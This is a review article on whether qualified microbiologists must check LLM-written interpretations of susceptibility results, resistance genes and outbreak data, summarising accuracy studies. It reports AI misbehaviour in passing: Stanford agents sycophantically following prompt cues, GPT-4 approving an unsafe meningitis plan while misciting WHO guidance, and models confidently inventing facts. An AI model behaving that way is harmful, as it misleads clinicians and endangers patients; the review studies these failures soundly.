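# Expert review of AI-generated microbiological interpretation in diagnosis, surveillance and outbreak response

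## What do microbiologists decide, and where do language models come in?

Clinical microbiologists identify the microbes behind an infection and test which drugs stop them growing. They also pool results from many patients to track drug resistance and investigate outbreaks. Both jobs end in interpretation, the step from a finding (a gene, a clear zone around an antibiotic disk, a cluster of similar genomes) to a conclusion about a patient or a population. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, can now write such conclusions, and hospitals and health agencies have to decide whether a qualified person must check them before anyone acts on them. That decision depends largely on which parts of the work are measurement and which are judgement, and even a single blood culture involves plenty of both.

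### One blood culture, from bottle to report

When doctors suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills roughly 20 to 30% of those who develop it, they start broad-spectrum antibiotics before they know which microbe is responsible. They also send blood to the laboratory in bottles of nutrient broth, which an incubator monitors for growth. *Rapid Microbiological Diagnostics for Sepsis* (Harrison, Sohani and colleagues, 2026) puts the median wait for growth at about 12 hours. A technician then stains a smear from the bottle (the Gram stain), which within an hour shows the shape of the bacteria and whether they are Gram-positive or Gram-negative, the two broad groups. The technician also spreads some of the fluid on agar plates to grow separate colonies. In a traditional workflow, the laboratory identifies the species 24 to 48 hours after the bottle turns positive, and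 finds out which drugs work against it after about 48 to 72 hours.

Mass spectrometry, which matches the masses of a microbe's proteins against a reference library, has made identification faster. In a large randomised trial cited by Harrison and colleagues, running it directly on positive bottles cut the time to identification from 56.5 to 38.5 hours, though the trial showed no mortality benefit. Limited opening hours also delay results. At the laboratory described in *Optimizing blood culture diagnostics through laboratory automation*, before a reorganisation, bottles that turned positive after 5 p.m. were not processed until staff returned.

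Microbiologists first judge whether the microbe matters, because skin bacteria easily get into blood culture bottles. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Role of the clinical microbiology service in antimicrobial stewardship* (2018) includes sample report comments for both a probable infection and an unclear result. *Staphylococcus aureus* in blood is rarely a contaminant, and about 21% of patients with it die within 30 days. A coagulase-negative staphylococcus, a common skin bacterium, in a single set of bottles could mean infection or contamination, and the laboratory cannot tell which without knowing the patient's condition.

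Antimicrobial susceptibility testing (AST) is also a measurement. The laboratory either exposes the microbe to a series of drug concentrations and records the lowest that stops growth, the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), or places a disk containing the drug on a plate of bacteria and measures the clear zone around it in millimetres. Staff then compare the result with a breakpoint, a threshold that a standards body publishes for a given drug and species. The two main bodies are the European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST) and the US-based Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute. In an example from EUCAST's *Clinical breakpoints and dosing of antibiotics*, an MIC of 1 mg/L or less is categorised as S, one above 8 mg/L as R, and anything in between as I.

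In EUCAST's *Definitions of S, I and R*, S means that a standard dose of the drug will very probably work. I means that the drug will very probably work when exposure is higher, either because the dose is larger or because the drug concentrates at the site of infection. R means that the drug will probably fail even at higher exposure. Until 2019, EUCAST used I to mean "intermediate". CA-SFM (2025), the French committee for susceptibility testing, now asks laboratories to stop reporting I and prefers "susceptible at high dosage".

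Looking up a breakpoint is clerical work unless the result falls in a range that EUCAST marks as an area of technical uncertainty, where it leaves the response to the laboratory. EUCAST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the right response depends on the type of sample, the severity of the disease, the other drugs available and whether staff can consult the treating doctors. Some rare species have no breakpoint at all. EUCAST gives the example of *Arcanobacterium haemolyticum* with an erythromycin MIC of 0.5 mg/L. Its database has no erythromycin data for that species, but Gram-positive bacteria that count as susceptible normally have MICs below 1 mg/L, and mostly below 0.5 mg/L, so this isolate (the microbe grown from one sample) is probably susceptible too. This is reasoning by analogy, and a language model can write a fluent argument of this kind whether or not the analogy holds.

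Next, staff check the whole pattern of results against interpretive rules. EUCAST's *Expert Rules* lists such rules in tables and grades each one from A (supported by clinical studies) to C (supported only by laboratory data). For example, some staphylococci that test resistant to erythromycin but susceptible to clindamycin can produce clindamycin-resistant mutants during treatment. If the laboratory detects this trait, EUCAST recommends reporting clindamycin as resistant (R) despite the test result, perhaps with a comment that short courses for minor skin infections remain possible. Other rules help catch mistakes. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* is nearly always resistant to ampicillin, and EUCAST's *Expert rules and expected phenotypes* advises laboratories to be suspicious of any result that contradicts such an expectation.

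The doctor sees only part of this. In the Australian Commission's example for *Escherichia coli* from urine, the laboratory reports ciprofloxacin only if the isolate resists ampicillin, cefazolin and amoxicillin–clavulanate, which steers prescribers towards narrower drugs. When a microbe is probably living on the patient without causing infection, the Commission advises withholding the drug results. A written comment may explain what the finding means. Laboratories phone through urgent findings. In a study of 123 patients with important positive blood cultures, cited by the Commission, doctors changed treatment for 36% after the Gram stain and for another 50% after the later results. Another study found errors in 3.5% of outgoing laboratory calls, until the laboratory asked listeners to read the result back.

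### Why a resistance gene does not prove resistance

Beta-lactams, which include penicillins, cephalosporins and carbapenems, are among the most widely used antibiotics. Many Gram-negative bacteria resist these drugs with enzymes that break them down, and the type of enzyme affects which antibiotics still work.

Extended-spectrum beta-lactamases (ESBLs) destroy penicillins and most cephalosporins, including ceftriaxone, but generally not carbapenems. Laboratories often presume an ESBL from a raised ceftriaxone minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) without testing for the gene. Guideline Central (2026) reports that the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) raised the cut-off to 4 µg/mL or more in July 2026. *Evaluation of Aminoglycoside Dosing Regimens Adjusted for Renal Function* followed the older convention of 2 µg/mL.

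AmpC resistance is harder to infer from a susceptibility test. Some species carry the gene on their chromosome and make more of the enzyme when certain antibiotics are present, so an isolate can test susceptible to ceftriaxone and still become resistant during treatment. PeaceHealth (2026), a US hospital network, rates this risk as moderate in *Enterobacter cloacae* and *Klebsiella aerogenes* and lowest in *Serratia marcescens*, so a susceptible result is more reliable in some species than in others. Guideline Central also notes a new exception in the IDSA guidance, which depends on clinical information that no laboratory instrument has. A patient with a non-severe infection who is already improving on ceftriaxone, and whose doctors have controlled the source of infection, may reasonably finish the course.

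Carbapenemases break down carbapenems, which doctors often reserve for resistant infections. ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, has found that a growing share of carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* carries NDM, a carbapenemase that also makes bacteria resistant to several newer drugs, including ceftazidime-avibactam. Some bacteria that produce carbapenemases still test S or I to carbapenems. EUCAST asks laboratories to attach a warning to those results because it is uncertain whether carbapenem treatment will work.

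In that case the doctor learns something from the mechanism that the susceptibility category leaves out. But a microbe can also carry a resistance gene without being resistant. *E. coli* normally has an *ampC* gene but makes too little of the enzyme for it to matter. A microbe's genotype is the set of genes it carries, and its phenotype is how it behaves, for example whether a drug stops its growth. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists other factors that can affect how well genotype predicts phenotype: the exact variant, the number of copies, the promoter that controls expression, the host species and the quality of the sequence.

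The absence of a resistance gene does not prove susceptibility either. Rapid gene panels search for a fixed list of targets (ten resistance genes in one common product). Harrison and colleagues point out that these panels miss resistance caused by altered gene expression, a less permeable cell wall or an uncommon enzyme. Whole-genome sequencing covers more of the genome. In a review for EUCAST, *The role of whole genome sequencing in antimicrobial susceptibility prediction of bacteria*, Samuelsen, López-Causapé and colleagues (2026) found progress, especially for tuberculosis, but concluded that important challenges remain before doctors can base treatment decisions on sequencing.

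### From one patient to many

Hospitals also compile these reports into a yearly antibiogram, a table of how often local isolates of each species are susceptible to each drug, and use it to choose first-line treatment. The Australian Commission wants a clinical microbiologist or infectious disease physician to interpret the table for clinicians. Reported resistance can rise without any change in the bacteria. When EUCAST introduced new breakpoints for anaerobic bacteria, for example, meropenem resistance in *Bacteroides fragilis* went from 5 to 17%. Counting I together with R, an old practice that EUCAST now rejects, also inflates resistance rates. The epidemiological cut-off, the highest MIC found in bacteria with no detectable resistance to the drug, is a steadier threshold for tracking change over time.

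Outbreak investigators also sequence isolates from several patients and count the genetic differences between them. Very few differences suggest a recent common source. The count alone cannot establish who infected whom, or whether a ward, a sink or a meal was responsible, so investigators interpret it alongside admission dates, bed moves and interviews. Ang and colleagues cite a pre-LLM study of DNA from the New York subway as a warning, because experts and public health officials later had to clarify what its apparent traces of pathogens meant.

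### What an LLM adds, and where

An LLM learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. It makes no measurements, and it can hallucinate, which means producing fluent statements that are false or unsupported. A model whose training data predates July 2026 would probably give the old ESBL cut-off if asked for it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a partial remedy. Software first searches chosen documents, such as the current guideline, and gives the model the relevant passages. In a tool-using agent, the model can also query the laboratory database, run a gene-finding program, fetch a breakpoint table and draft a report from the results. Ang and colleagues warn that a retrieval system may cite a real source but apply it to the wrong organism or database release. Breakpoint tables carry this risk because they change often. EUCAST's *Clinical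 Breakpoint Tables* list version 16.1 as valid for about six months, from 24 June to 31 December 2026.

Laboratories have used other kinds of automation for years. A rule-based expert system, which might apply the clindamycin rule above, gives the same answer each time, and staff can trace which rule produced it, but the system can't interpret a case that no rule covers. Image classifiers typically assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels. *Potential roles for artificial intelligence in clinical microbiology* (Graf, Soliman and colleagues, 2025) describes their use on Gram stains and culture plates. An LLM can produce a prose answer for almost any case, including ones where it has no sound basis for an answer, and that answer may change with the wording of the question or the model version.

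The main places where an LLM could enter the work differ in what it receives and in who is equipped to check it.

| Task | The model receives | The model produces | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading AST results | MICs or zone sizes, species, breakpoints | S, I or R and a suspected mechanism | Clinical microbiologist |
| Explaining genomic findings | Gene lists or genome comparisons from other software | An account of likely resistance or relatedness | Bioinformatician and microbiologist |
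| Drafting comments | Final results, clinical details | Advice to the treating doctor | Clinical microbiologist or infectious disease physician |
| Extracting data from free text | Old reports, clinical notes | Entries in a surveillance database | Epidemiologist with access to the original text |
| Screening outbreak news | Articles and bulletins, of the kind the World Health Organization's EIOS system gathers | A shortlist of possible outbreaks | Epidemiologist |

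### Measuring how often the answer is right

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or model detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it classifies as negative. Positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct.

The ceftriaxone cut-off for presuming an ESBL shows how widely sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value can differ. In *Establishing the Optimal Ceftriaxone MIC for Predicting ESBL Production in Bloodstream Infections*, sequencing found ESBL genes in 362 of 387 isolates with an MIC of 2 µg/mL or more. Presuming an ESBL at 4 µg/mL or above identifies 361 of the 362, a sensitivity of 99.7%. It also wrongly flags 18 of the 25 isolates without an ESBL gene, a specificity of 28%. Including isolates below 2 µg/mL would raise the specificity, because most of them would be true negatives. The positive predictive value is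 still 95%, because nearly every isolate in the group had an ESBL. Raising the cut-off to 32 µg/mL would remove the false positives but miss 13 ESBL producers.

When outbreaks are rare, most of a model's alerts can be false even if its sensitivity and specificity are high. Suppose a model that screens news for outbreaks has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and reads 10,000 items, of which 100 concern a real outbreak. It flags 95 of those and 495 others, so only 16% of its alerts are correct. Errors also differ in their consequences. In susceptibility testing, a false "susceptible" result can leave a septic patient on a drug that fails, while a false "resistant" result usually leads the doctor to choose a broader drug than necessary.

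### Three ways to arrange review, and who reviews

Expert review means a check by a qualified person who has the evidence, time and authority to change or reject an output. Someone who sees only the finished paragraph, without the MICs or gene list behind it, cannot do this.

The strictest arrangement is approval before release, in which nobody acts on an output until an expert has accepted it. In review by exception, set rules send certain outputs, such as every suspected carbapenemase, to an expert, and the rest are released without review. Laboratories already use validated rules like these to release many routine results, a practice called autoverification. In a sampled audit, experts check a random share of outputs after release to estimate the error rate. This can expose a failing system but comes too late for a patient already treated on the basis of a wrong report. An organisation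 can combine an audit with either of the other two arrangements.

The right expert depends on the claim. Clinical microbiologists know the tests and how they can fail, and infectious disease physicians know the patient and the treatment options. Bioinformaticians can tell whether the software, its settings and its reference database suit the question. Epidemiologists judge whether cases fit together in time and place. Ang and colleagues suggest that outbreak and resistance claims may need several of these experts together. An epidemiologist is unlikely to notice an outdated breakpoint, and a microbiologist looking at two near-identical genomes may have no way of knowing that the patients were never in the same hospital.

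## How accurate are language models at interpreting microbiology results?

Language models do well on narrow questions with clean inputs, such as identifying the resistance mechanism that best explains a set of susceptibility results. In a July 2026 test of that task, GPT-5 agreed with a specialist on 95.7% of cases. Models do much worse when they have to use a patient's records to work out what the patient needs. In one comparison, a chatbot gave harmful or inadequate advice about three times as often as a hospital's specialists. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have since outperformed, so it is a better guide to which tasks are hard than to how often a model of late 2026 would get them wrong.

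### Recognising resistance mechanisms

*GPT-4-based AI agents* (Giske, Bressan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of GPT-4's November 2023 version on 225 Gram-negative isolates from routine samples in Zurich. The researchers gave the model EUCAST's breakpoint tables, guidance on detecting resistance mechanisms and expert rules. For each isolate, the model received photographs of the disk diffusion plates and a table of zone diameters, and had to answer yes or no to whether the isolate produced an ESBL, an AmpC enzyme or a carbapenemase. Three microbiologists, each with at least five years' experience in routine diagnostics, did the same task. The researchers compared the model's and the microbiologists' answers with the laboratory's original results, which included confirmatory tests for any isolate that looked suspicious.

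| Mechanism | Microbiologists: sensitivity | Microbiologists: specificity | GPT-4 agent: sensitivity | GPT-4 agent: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBL | 98.0% | 99.1% | 95.4% | 69.2% |
| AmpC | 96.8% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 86.3% |
| Carbapenemase | 95.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 98.8% |

(Figures are medians of three microbiologists and of three runs of the agent.)

The agent missed few resistant isolates, but it raised far more false alarms than the microbiologists. It flagged an ESBL in about three in ten isolates that had none, compared with about one in a hundred for the microbiologists. It often went wrong on isolates that resisted amoxicillin but were susceptible to amoxicillin–clavulanate, a pattern that a much weaker enzyme can explain. These false alarms are tolerable in a screening tool because the laboratory confirms suspected mechanisms anyway, although extra confirmatory tests cost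 money and delay the report. The agent appeared to do better than the microbiologists on carbapenemases, but only by about one isolate, and Giske and colleagues say this may be coincidence.

The agent was also less consistent than the microbiologists. All three microbiologists agreed on 94.4% of the calls, whereas three runs of the agent on the same material agreed on only 81.9%, and on 72.3% for AmpC. A laboratory could therefore get a different answer by asking again. Giske and colleagues also noticed cases in which the agent named the right mechanism but gave a wrong argument for it, though they did not count them.

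Without the EUCAST documents and the tailored instructions, GPT-4 gave a usable answer for only 19.6% of the calls. The agent's scores are slightly inflated because the researchers excluded 38 of 900 calls, in some cases because GPT-4 had given no clear interpretation. A working laboratory would still have to deal with those isolates.

In *A custom GPT-based model for the automated analysis and interpretation*, a 2026 study from a hospital in Bogotá, Sprockel Díaz, Sotomonte and Buitrago gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instructions, some reference literature and 210 antibiograms, each listing the S, I and R results for one isolate. The models had to sort each antibiogram into one of six groups: no resistance, three kinds of beta-lactamase of increasing breadth (penicillinase, broad-spectrum and ESBL), AmpC, or carbapenem resistance.

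GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 201 of the 210 isolates (95.7%, 95% CI 92.0 to 98.0%) and Gemini on 193 (91.9%, 95% CI 87.4 to 95.0%). The confidence intervals overlap, but GPT-5 had a statistically significant lead on a second measure of agreement. Gemini was least accurate on AmpC, where it correctly identified 27 of 35 isolates, compared with 32 for GPT-5.

The researchers also sorted the errors by what might happen if a doctor acted on them. In overtreatment, the model suggests a broader resistance mechanism than the isolate has, and the patient gets an unnecessarily broad drug. In undertreatment, which is more dangerous, the model suggests a narrower mechanism, and the drug may fail. GPT-5 made 9 errors, 4 of overtreatment and 5 of undertreatment. Gemini made 17, with 7 of overtreatment and 10 of undertreatment. On an easier task, these newer models made fewer errors than the GPT-4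 agent had, but more than half of their errors were undertreatment.

The task was easier partly because the models were given only S, I and R, after the laboratory had measured the isolates and looked up the breakpoints. Without the MIC, a model cannot identify a result that lies just below a breakpoint or in an area of technical uncertainty. It also cannot easily flag a possible carbapenemase in an isolate that still tests susceptible to carbapenems, which is one of the situations where a microbiologist's interpretation adds most.

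The reference standard was also weak. A single infectious disease specialist supplied the right answers, so readers cannot tell a model's mistakes from ordinary disagreement between experts. The laboratory had run a confirmatory carbapenemase test on only 12 of the 33 carbapenem-resistant isolates. The researchers chose isolates with one predominant resistance mechanism wherever possible. Isolates can also carry an ESBL and AmpC together, or an AmpC gene that becomes active only during treatment, and the study did not examine how the models handle such cases. Sprockel Díaz and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems fair.

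### Why a high score can still mean many false alarms

The Bogotá researchers chose their isolates so that each of the six groups had enough cases. That makes sense for comparing mechanisms, but it made resistance, including carbapenem resistance, much more common in the sample than it is in many laboratories.

In the study, 33 of 210 isolates (15.7%) were carbapenem-resistant. Gemini identified 30 of them, a sensitivity of 90.9%. It wrongly classified 5 of the other 177 isolates as carbapenem-resistant, a specificity of 97.2%. Of its 35 positive calls, 30 were right, so the positive predictive value ("precision" in the study) was 85.7%.

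Suppose a hospital uses the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 10,000 isolates, 2% of which are carbapenem-resistant.

| | Study sample | Hospital with 2% resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates | 210 | 10,000 |
| Carbapenem-resistant | 33 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 182 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 277 |
| Positive predictive value | 85.7% | about 40% |

Six in ten of the model's resistance flags would be false, though the model is no worse than before. Its negative calls would become more reliable, with 18 resistant isolates among the roughly 9,500 it did not flag.

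The 40% is probably too pessimistic for a real hospital. Of the 177 isolates without carbapenem resistance in the study, 122 had some other resistance mechanism, which makes them easier to mistake for carbapenem-resistant isolates than the fully susceptible ones that make up most of a routine workload. GPT-5 raised no false alarms in these 177 isolates, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.7%. At that rate, with 2% of isolates resistant, its positive predictive value would be about 54%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a laboratory would need to test around 3,000 isolates without carbapenem resistance and get no false alarms.

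### Factual questions, with and without a textbook

Hopes for making models reliable rest largely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Retrieval-augmented generation salvages poor performance from large language models*, Perkins, Anderson and Spies (2025) tested it on 70 multiple-choice questions about clinical microbiology. Without RAG, GPT-4 answered 71.4% correctly and Claude 3 Sonnet 58.6%. When the researchers supplied the *Manual of Clinical Microbiology*, a standard reference work, GPT-4's score rose to 90% and Claude 3 Sonnet's to 92.9%.

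The unaided models' mistakes were hard to spot because the explanations for wrong answers sounded as confident as those for right ones. The explanations for wrong answers often included false details about how a microbe grows or reacts in biochemical tests, such as that *Coxiella burnetii*, the cause of Q fever, tests positive for the enzyme urease. Perkins and colleagues point out that noticing an error like this takes considerable expertise.

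With the textbook, both models also got three questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. One concerned a patient who had only IgM antibodies against the parasite *Toxoplasma*. Without the textbook, the models correctly judged the result to be a false positive. With it, they found an accurate passage about IgM appearing before IgG and took the result for an early infection, overlooking how soon IgG normally follows. At least one of the other two errors is debatable, since the textbook may support the models' answer.

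Retrieval can lower accuracy more broadly when the documents don't suit the question. *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which now covers the newer Qwen3.8 model, tested a 27-billion-parameter version of that model with the antimicrobial guidance of a large Beijing hospital. On 123 treatment cases from that hospital, retrieval raised the model's average score from 0.748 to 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on 100 published case challenges from the medical journal JAMA, it lowered the score from 0.509 to 0.467. Two versions with extra training showed the same pattern.

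Li and colleagues suggest that the hospital's guidance may differ from the guidelines behind JAMA's answers. Many of the JAMA cases also had little to do with antimicrobials, so the retrieved passages may have been a distraction. The drops are small, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two sets of cases could be due to chance. Another language model scored the answers, and no doctors attempted the cases for comparison.

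### Judging whether a patient needed a blood culture

Unnecessary blood cultures waste supplies and produce contaminated samples that can lead to needless treatment, so some hospitals review whether doctors had good reason to order a culture. The reviewer reads the patient's notes and applies a set of criteria. Two groups at Stanford tested language models on this task and got poor results.

In *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used one agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, to look for the criteria in each note and a second, built on o1-mini, to check the first. An infectious disease specialist had already judged 31 of the 67 orders appropriate and 36 inappropriate. The agents recognised 77.4% of the appropriate orders but only 36.1% of the inappropriate ones. Overall, they were right about 55%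 of the time, which is close to chance.

The wording of the prompts had a large effect. When the first agent knew that it was judging whether a blood culture was appropriate, it consistently agreed with the doctors who had ordered it. When the researchers told the second agent that the first might make mistakes, it overruled the first in nearly every case. Giving the answer that a prompt seems to suggest is a form of sycophancy. The researchers then removed the cues and asked only whether the patient met certain criteria for an unnamed test. The figures above come from this improved version. Even then, single words seemed to influence the agents too much. "Sepsis" appeared in 34% of their justifications for calling an order appropriate and in 9% of those for calling it inappropriate.

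Part of the failure came from the set-up, not the models. Some patients had nearly 500 notes, and the system approved an order if even one note met the criteria, which gave it many chances to approve. Requiring a majority of notes to meet the criteria raised specificity to 97% but cut sensitivity to zero. Lowering the threshold to 10% of notes gave a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 50%, which was still not very useful.

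In *Performance of an Expert Recommendation Framework for Blood Culture Stewardship*, Marshall, Amrollahi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 use published criteria to estimate the risk of bloodstream infection for 1,013 emergency department blood culture orders, then compared its estimates with the culture results. The model caught 96% of the positive cultures but also flagged many that were negative. The paper reports a specificity of 16%, but its own counts (315 false positives among 591 negative cultures) imply about 47%. Four physicians who applied the same criteria to 108 cases achieved a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 57%. This comparison is loose because the physicians reviewed far fewer cases, with a much higher share of positive cultures.

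### Advising on treatment

The choice of antibiotic depends on the laboratory result, the site of infection, the patient's kidney function and allergies, and previous treatment. In *Comparing large language models for antibiotic prescribing in different clinical scenarios*, De Vito, Geremia and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 cases around real susceptibility results and gave them to 14 chatbots in September 2024. Nine infectious disease specialists judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

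Accuracy varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1 chose a correct antibiotic in 43 of the 60 cases and a wrong one in only one, with the rest partly correct or broader than necessary. The standard version of Gemini was correct in 19 and wrong in 14. Across all models, 64% of answers were correct for Gram-positive bacteria but only 38% for Gram-negative bacteria, where resistance mechanisms are more varied. For the organisms with the fewest treatment options, 19% of answers were wrong, about twice the overall rate. These models are now old, but it is worth checking newer ones for the same pattern, since a model can have a good average and still do poorly for the patients most at risk from a wrong answer.

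*Evolution of technology and disparities in antimicrobial stewardship* describes a separate study that compared a GPT chatbot with a hospital's antimicrobial stewardship team, the specialists who oversee antibiotic use. The chatbot, which had access to guidelines, gave harmful or inadequate recommendations on 13% of blood culture results, compared with 4% for the team. It interpreted rapid diagnostic tests well but was weaker at choosing drugs and further investigations. Most of its serious errors were failures to suggest an ultrasound scan of the heart when the infection might have reached the heart or blood vessels.

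Better support can help a lot here too. In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.6 and GPT-4o on the records of 331 patients with pneumonia in two Chinese hospitals. The models recommended antibiotics based on the admission notes and liver and kidney function tests. Two respiratory physicians reviewed the records and decided the right treatment. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of recommended drugs that were right with the share of right drugs that the model recommended, and has a maximum of 1.

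DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 0.42 on 98 patients from the second hospital, and 0.86 when the researchers gave it similar past patients with their treatments, passages from guidelines, and rules written by clinicians on matters such as contraindications and dose. At the first hospital, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.29 to 0.77 with the same help. Physicians reviewed 45 of the system's errors and judged 43 safe but suboptimal and two potentially unsafe. Those two arose because the model gave too little weight to liver or kidney function, although it had the test results.

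Some of this improvement may come from imitating local prescribing habits. At the first hospital, removing the similar past patients lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.81 to 0.72, while removing the guidelines lowered it only to 0.78. Prescribing at the second hospital was also fairly predictable, since quinolones made up 72% of the antibiotics there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that local preferences influenced the reference answers. Their models also had to choose before culture results were available, so the study provides little evidence about how well a model would adjust treatment once results arrived.

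The widest survey of this field, *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026), is a systematic review of 31 studies from 2023 to 2025. Agreement between models and infectious disease specialists on antibiotic treatment averaged about 50%. Ten of the studies reported unsafe recommendations, and ten reported fabricated or contradictory content. These counts don't give an error rate, because a study with one invented reference counts the same as a study with fifty. Disagreement with a specialist also doesn't always mean the model was wrong, since two specialists can reasonably choose different drugs for the same patient.

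The review is most useful for assessing the quality of the evidence. Twenty of the studies tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Twenty-one used invented or simplified cases instead of real patients' records, which probably made the models look better than they would in practice. Only 7 had a low risk of bias, and 12 had no expert comparison. Most tested each question only once, so they could not have detected the kind of inconsistency that appeared in Zurich.

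In a study of bloodstream infections from central lines, specificity rose from 35 to 75% when people added missing clinical information by hand, according to Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study. Gorenshtein and colleagues also credit this improvement to retrieval, but the result supports giving a model complete records and doesn't show whether software can find the missing information.

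### Newer models, and tests in which models match people

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, came fairly close by testing ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 cases from a textbook for medical students and junior doctors. Of these cases, 22 were in microbiology. Two specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. The models' main diagnosis fully matched the reference in 88%, 84% and 82% of cases, respectively, and they gave at least one clearly unsafe or guideline-breaking recommendation in 2%, 4% and 5%.

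Those rates are well below the 13% in the stewardship study, and better models are surely part of the reason. But textbook cases are tidy and include the information needed to solve them. The book was already in print, so the models may also have seen the cases in training. No doctors took the same test, so the results don't show whether the models had reached a specialist's level.

Models have matched or beaten people in some comparisons. *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* describes a test of six models on invented cases from Ireland, the UK, the US and Norway. The models prescribed accurately in 88 to 100% of cases, while general practitioners prescribed according to their national guidelines in 58 to 92%. The models were less reliable at citing the right national guideline, especially for Norway. The result matters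 because general practitioners prescribe many of the antibiotics that patients take, though they are a less demanding comparison than infectious disease specialists.

The clearest evidence that language models can match specialists comes from reading research papers. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) tested four models on 24 papers about whether a particular virus contributes to breast cancer. Answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano were statistically indistinguishable from those of a panel of experts in fields such as virology, oncology and clinical microbiology. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash too readily accepted that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. All four models had trouble finding contradictions within a paper. A laboratory might use such models to keep up with the literature,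 but the experiment involved no patient results.

Language models vary greatly in how often they claim knowledge they do not have. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 57 models how much they knew about 200 invented bacterial species, such as *Solispira lumina*, and allowed them to answer that no information was available. GPT-5 nano claimed some knowledge of 0.5% of the species, GPT-5 of 2.5%, and a small Llama model of 92%.

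With real species, accuracy depended heavily on the trait. The models averaged 90% on whether a species forms spores but only 53% on whether it forms biofilms, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to be more accurate when they rated their confidence higher.

Newer models differ just as widely. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a general knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that reports a "hallucination rate". This is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If two models each answered 75% of questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean wrong answers to about 15% of all questions, and a rate of 4% would mean wrong answers to only 1%. The benchmark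 does not measure knowledge of breakpoints or resistance genes, so a laboratory could not assume that these rates apply to its own work. It could run the same kind of test itself by including questions that have no good answer, such as the breakpoint for a species that has none.

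## Why require a microbiologist's approval, and what speaks against it?

The best reason to require approval is that the right conclusion often depends on facts that the model was not given but a microbiologist can find out. But review takes time, many places have nobody to do it, and a reviewer can change a right answer to a wrong one. On present evidence, the case for review is strongest where a conclusion would change a patient's treatment or start an outbreak response. Most of the arguments support a narrower requirement than approval of every output, and few support a permanent one.

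### Two calls for expert review

Ang and colleagues make the most direct case for expert review in microbiology. They rate explaining a term to a student as low risk, interpreting resistance genes as high risk, and inferring what a doctor or health agency should do as very high risk. They call language models "not suitable as independent decision support" for clinical and public health inference, and want a qualified expert to review every such output. The ratings are their own judgement, based on factors such as the harm an error could do and how much inference the task requires. They did not test any models, and their proposed framework for grading outputs sets no numerical thresholds, so a laboratory can't use it to determine how accurate a model would have to be before review became unnecessary.

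An earlier paper, *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), concluded that the models of the time were unsafe for infectious disease consultations. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan looked thorough but recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks, even though a randomised trial had found that early treatment increased mortality. When asked to check the plan, GPT-4 approved it and cited World Health Organization guidelines that actually advise strongly against early treatment. It corrected itself only when the researchers mentioned the trial, so the user had to know the answer already. Both models are now several generations old, and the example is better evidence of how an error can get past a check than of how often one would today.

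### Missing context and missing facts

One argument for review is that the same finding can support different conclusions, depending on the organism, the specimen and the patient. A model may receive only the finding, so someone who knows the other details should check its conclusion.

Ang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented report on a genome that contains *bla*CTX-M, a common type of ESBL gene. The draft concludes that the isolate resists all beta-lactams and that the hospital should treat it as an outbreak threat. But carbapenems generally still work against bacteria that produce ESBLs, and one genome can't show spread. The corrected version says only that the gene is consistent with possible ESBL resistance, and leaves treatment and outbreak significance open until there is more evidence. *Advantages and limitations of large language models for antibiotic prescribing*, by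 Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues, describes a similar mistake by ChatGPT. Researchers gave it a list of susceptibility results without the species or any clinical details. It sensibly suggested consulting a specialist, but also recommended meropenem, a carbapenem that might have been unnecessary.

Mistakes caused by missing context are as much a reason to improve the model's inputs as to have an expert check its answers. A laboratory could prevent some of them without a reviewer by giving the model the missing information or by blocking any request that lacks a species and specimen type.

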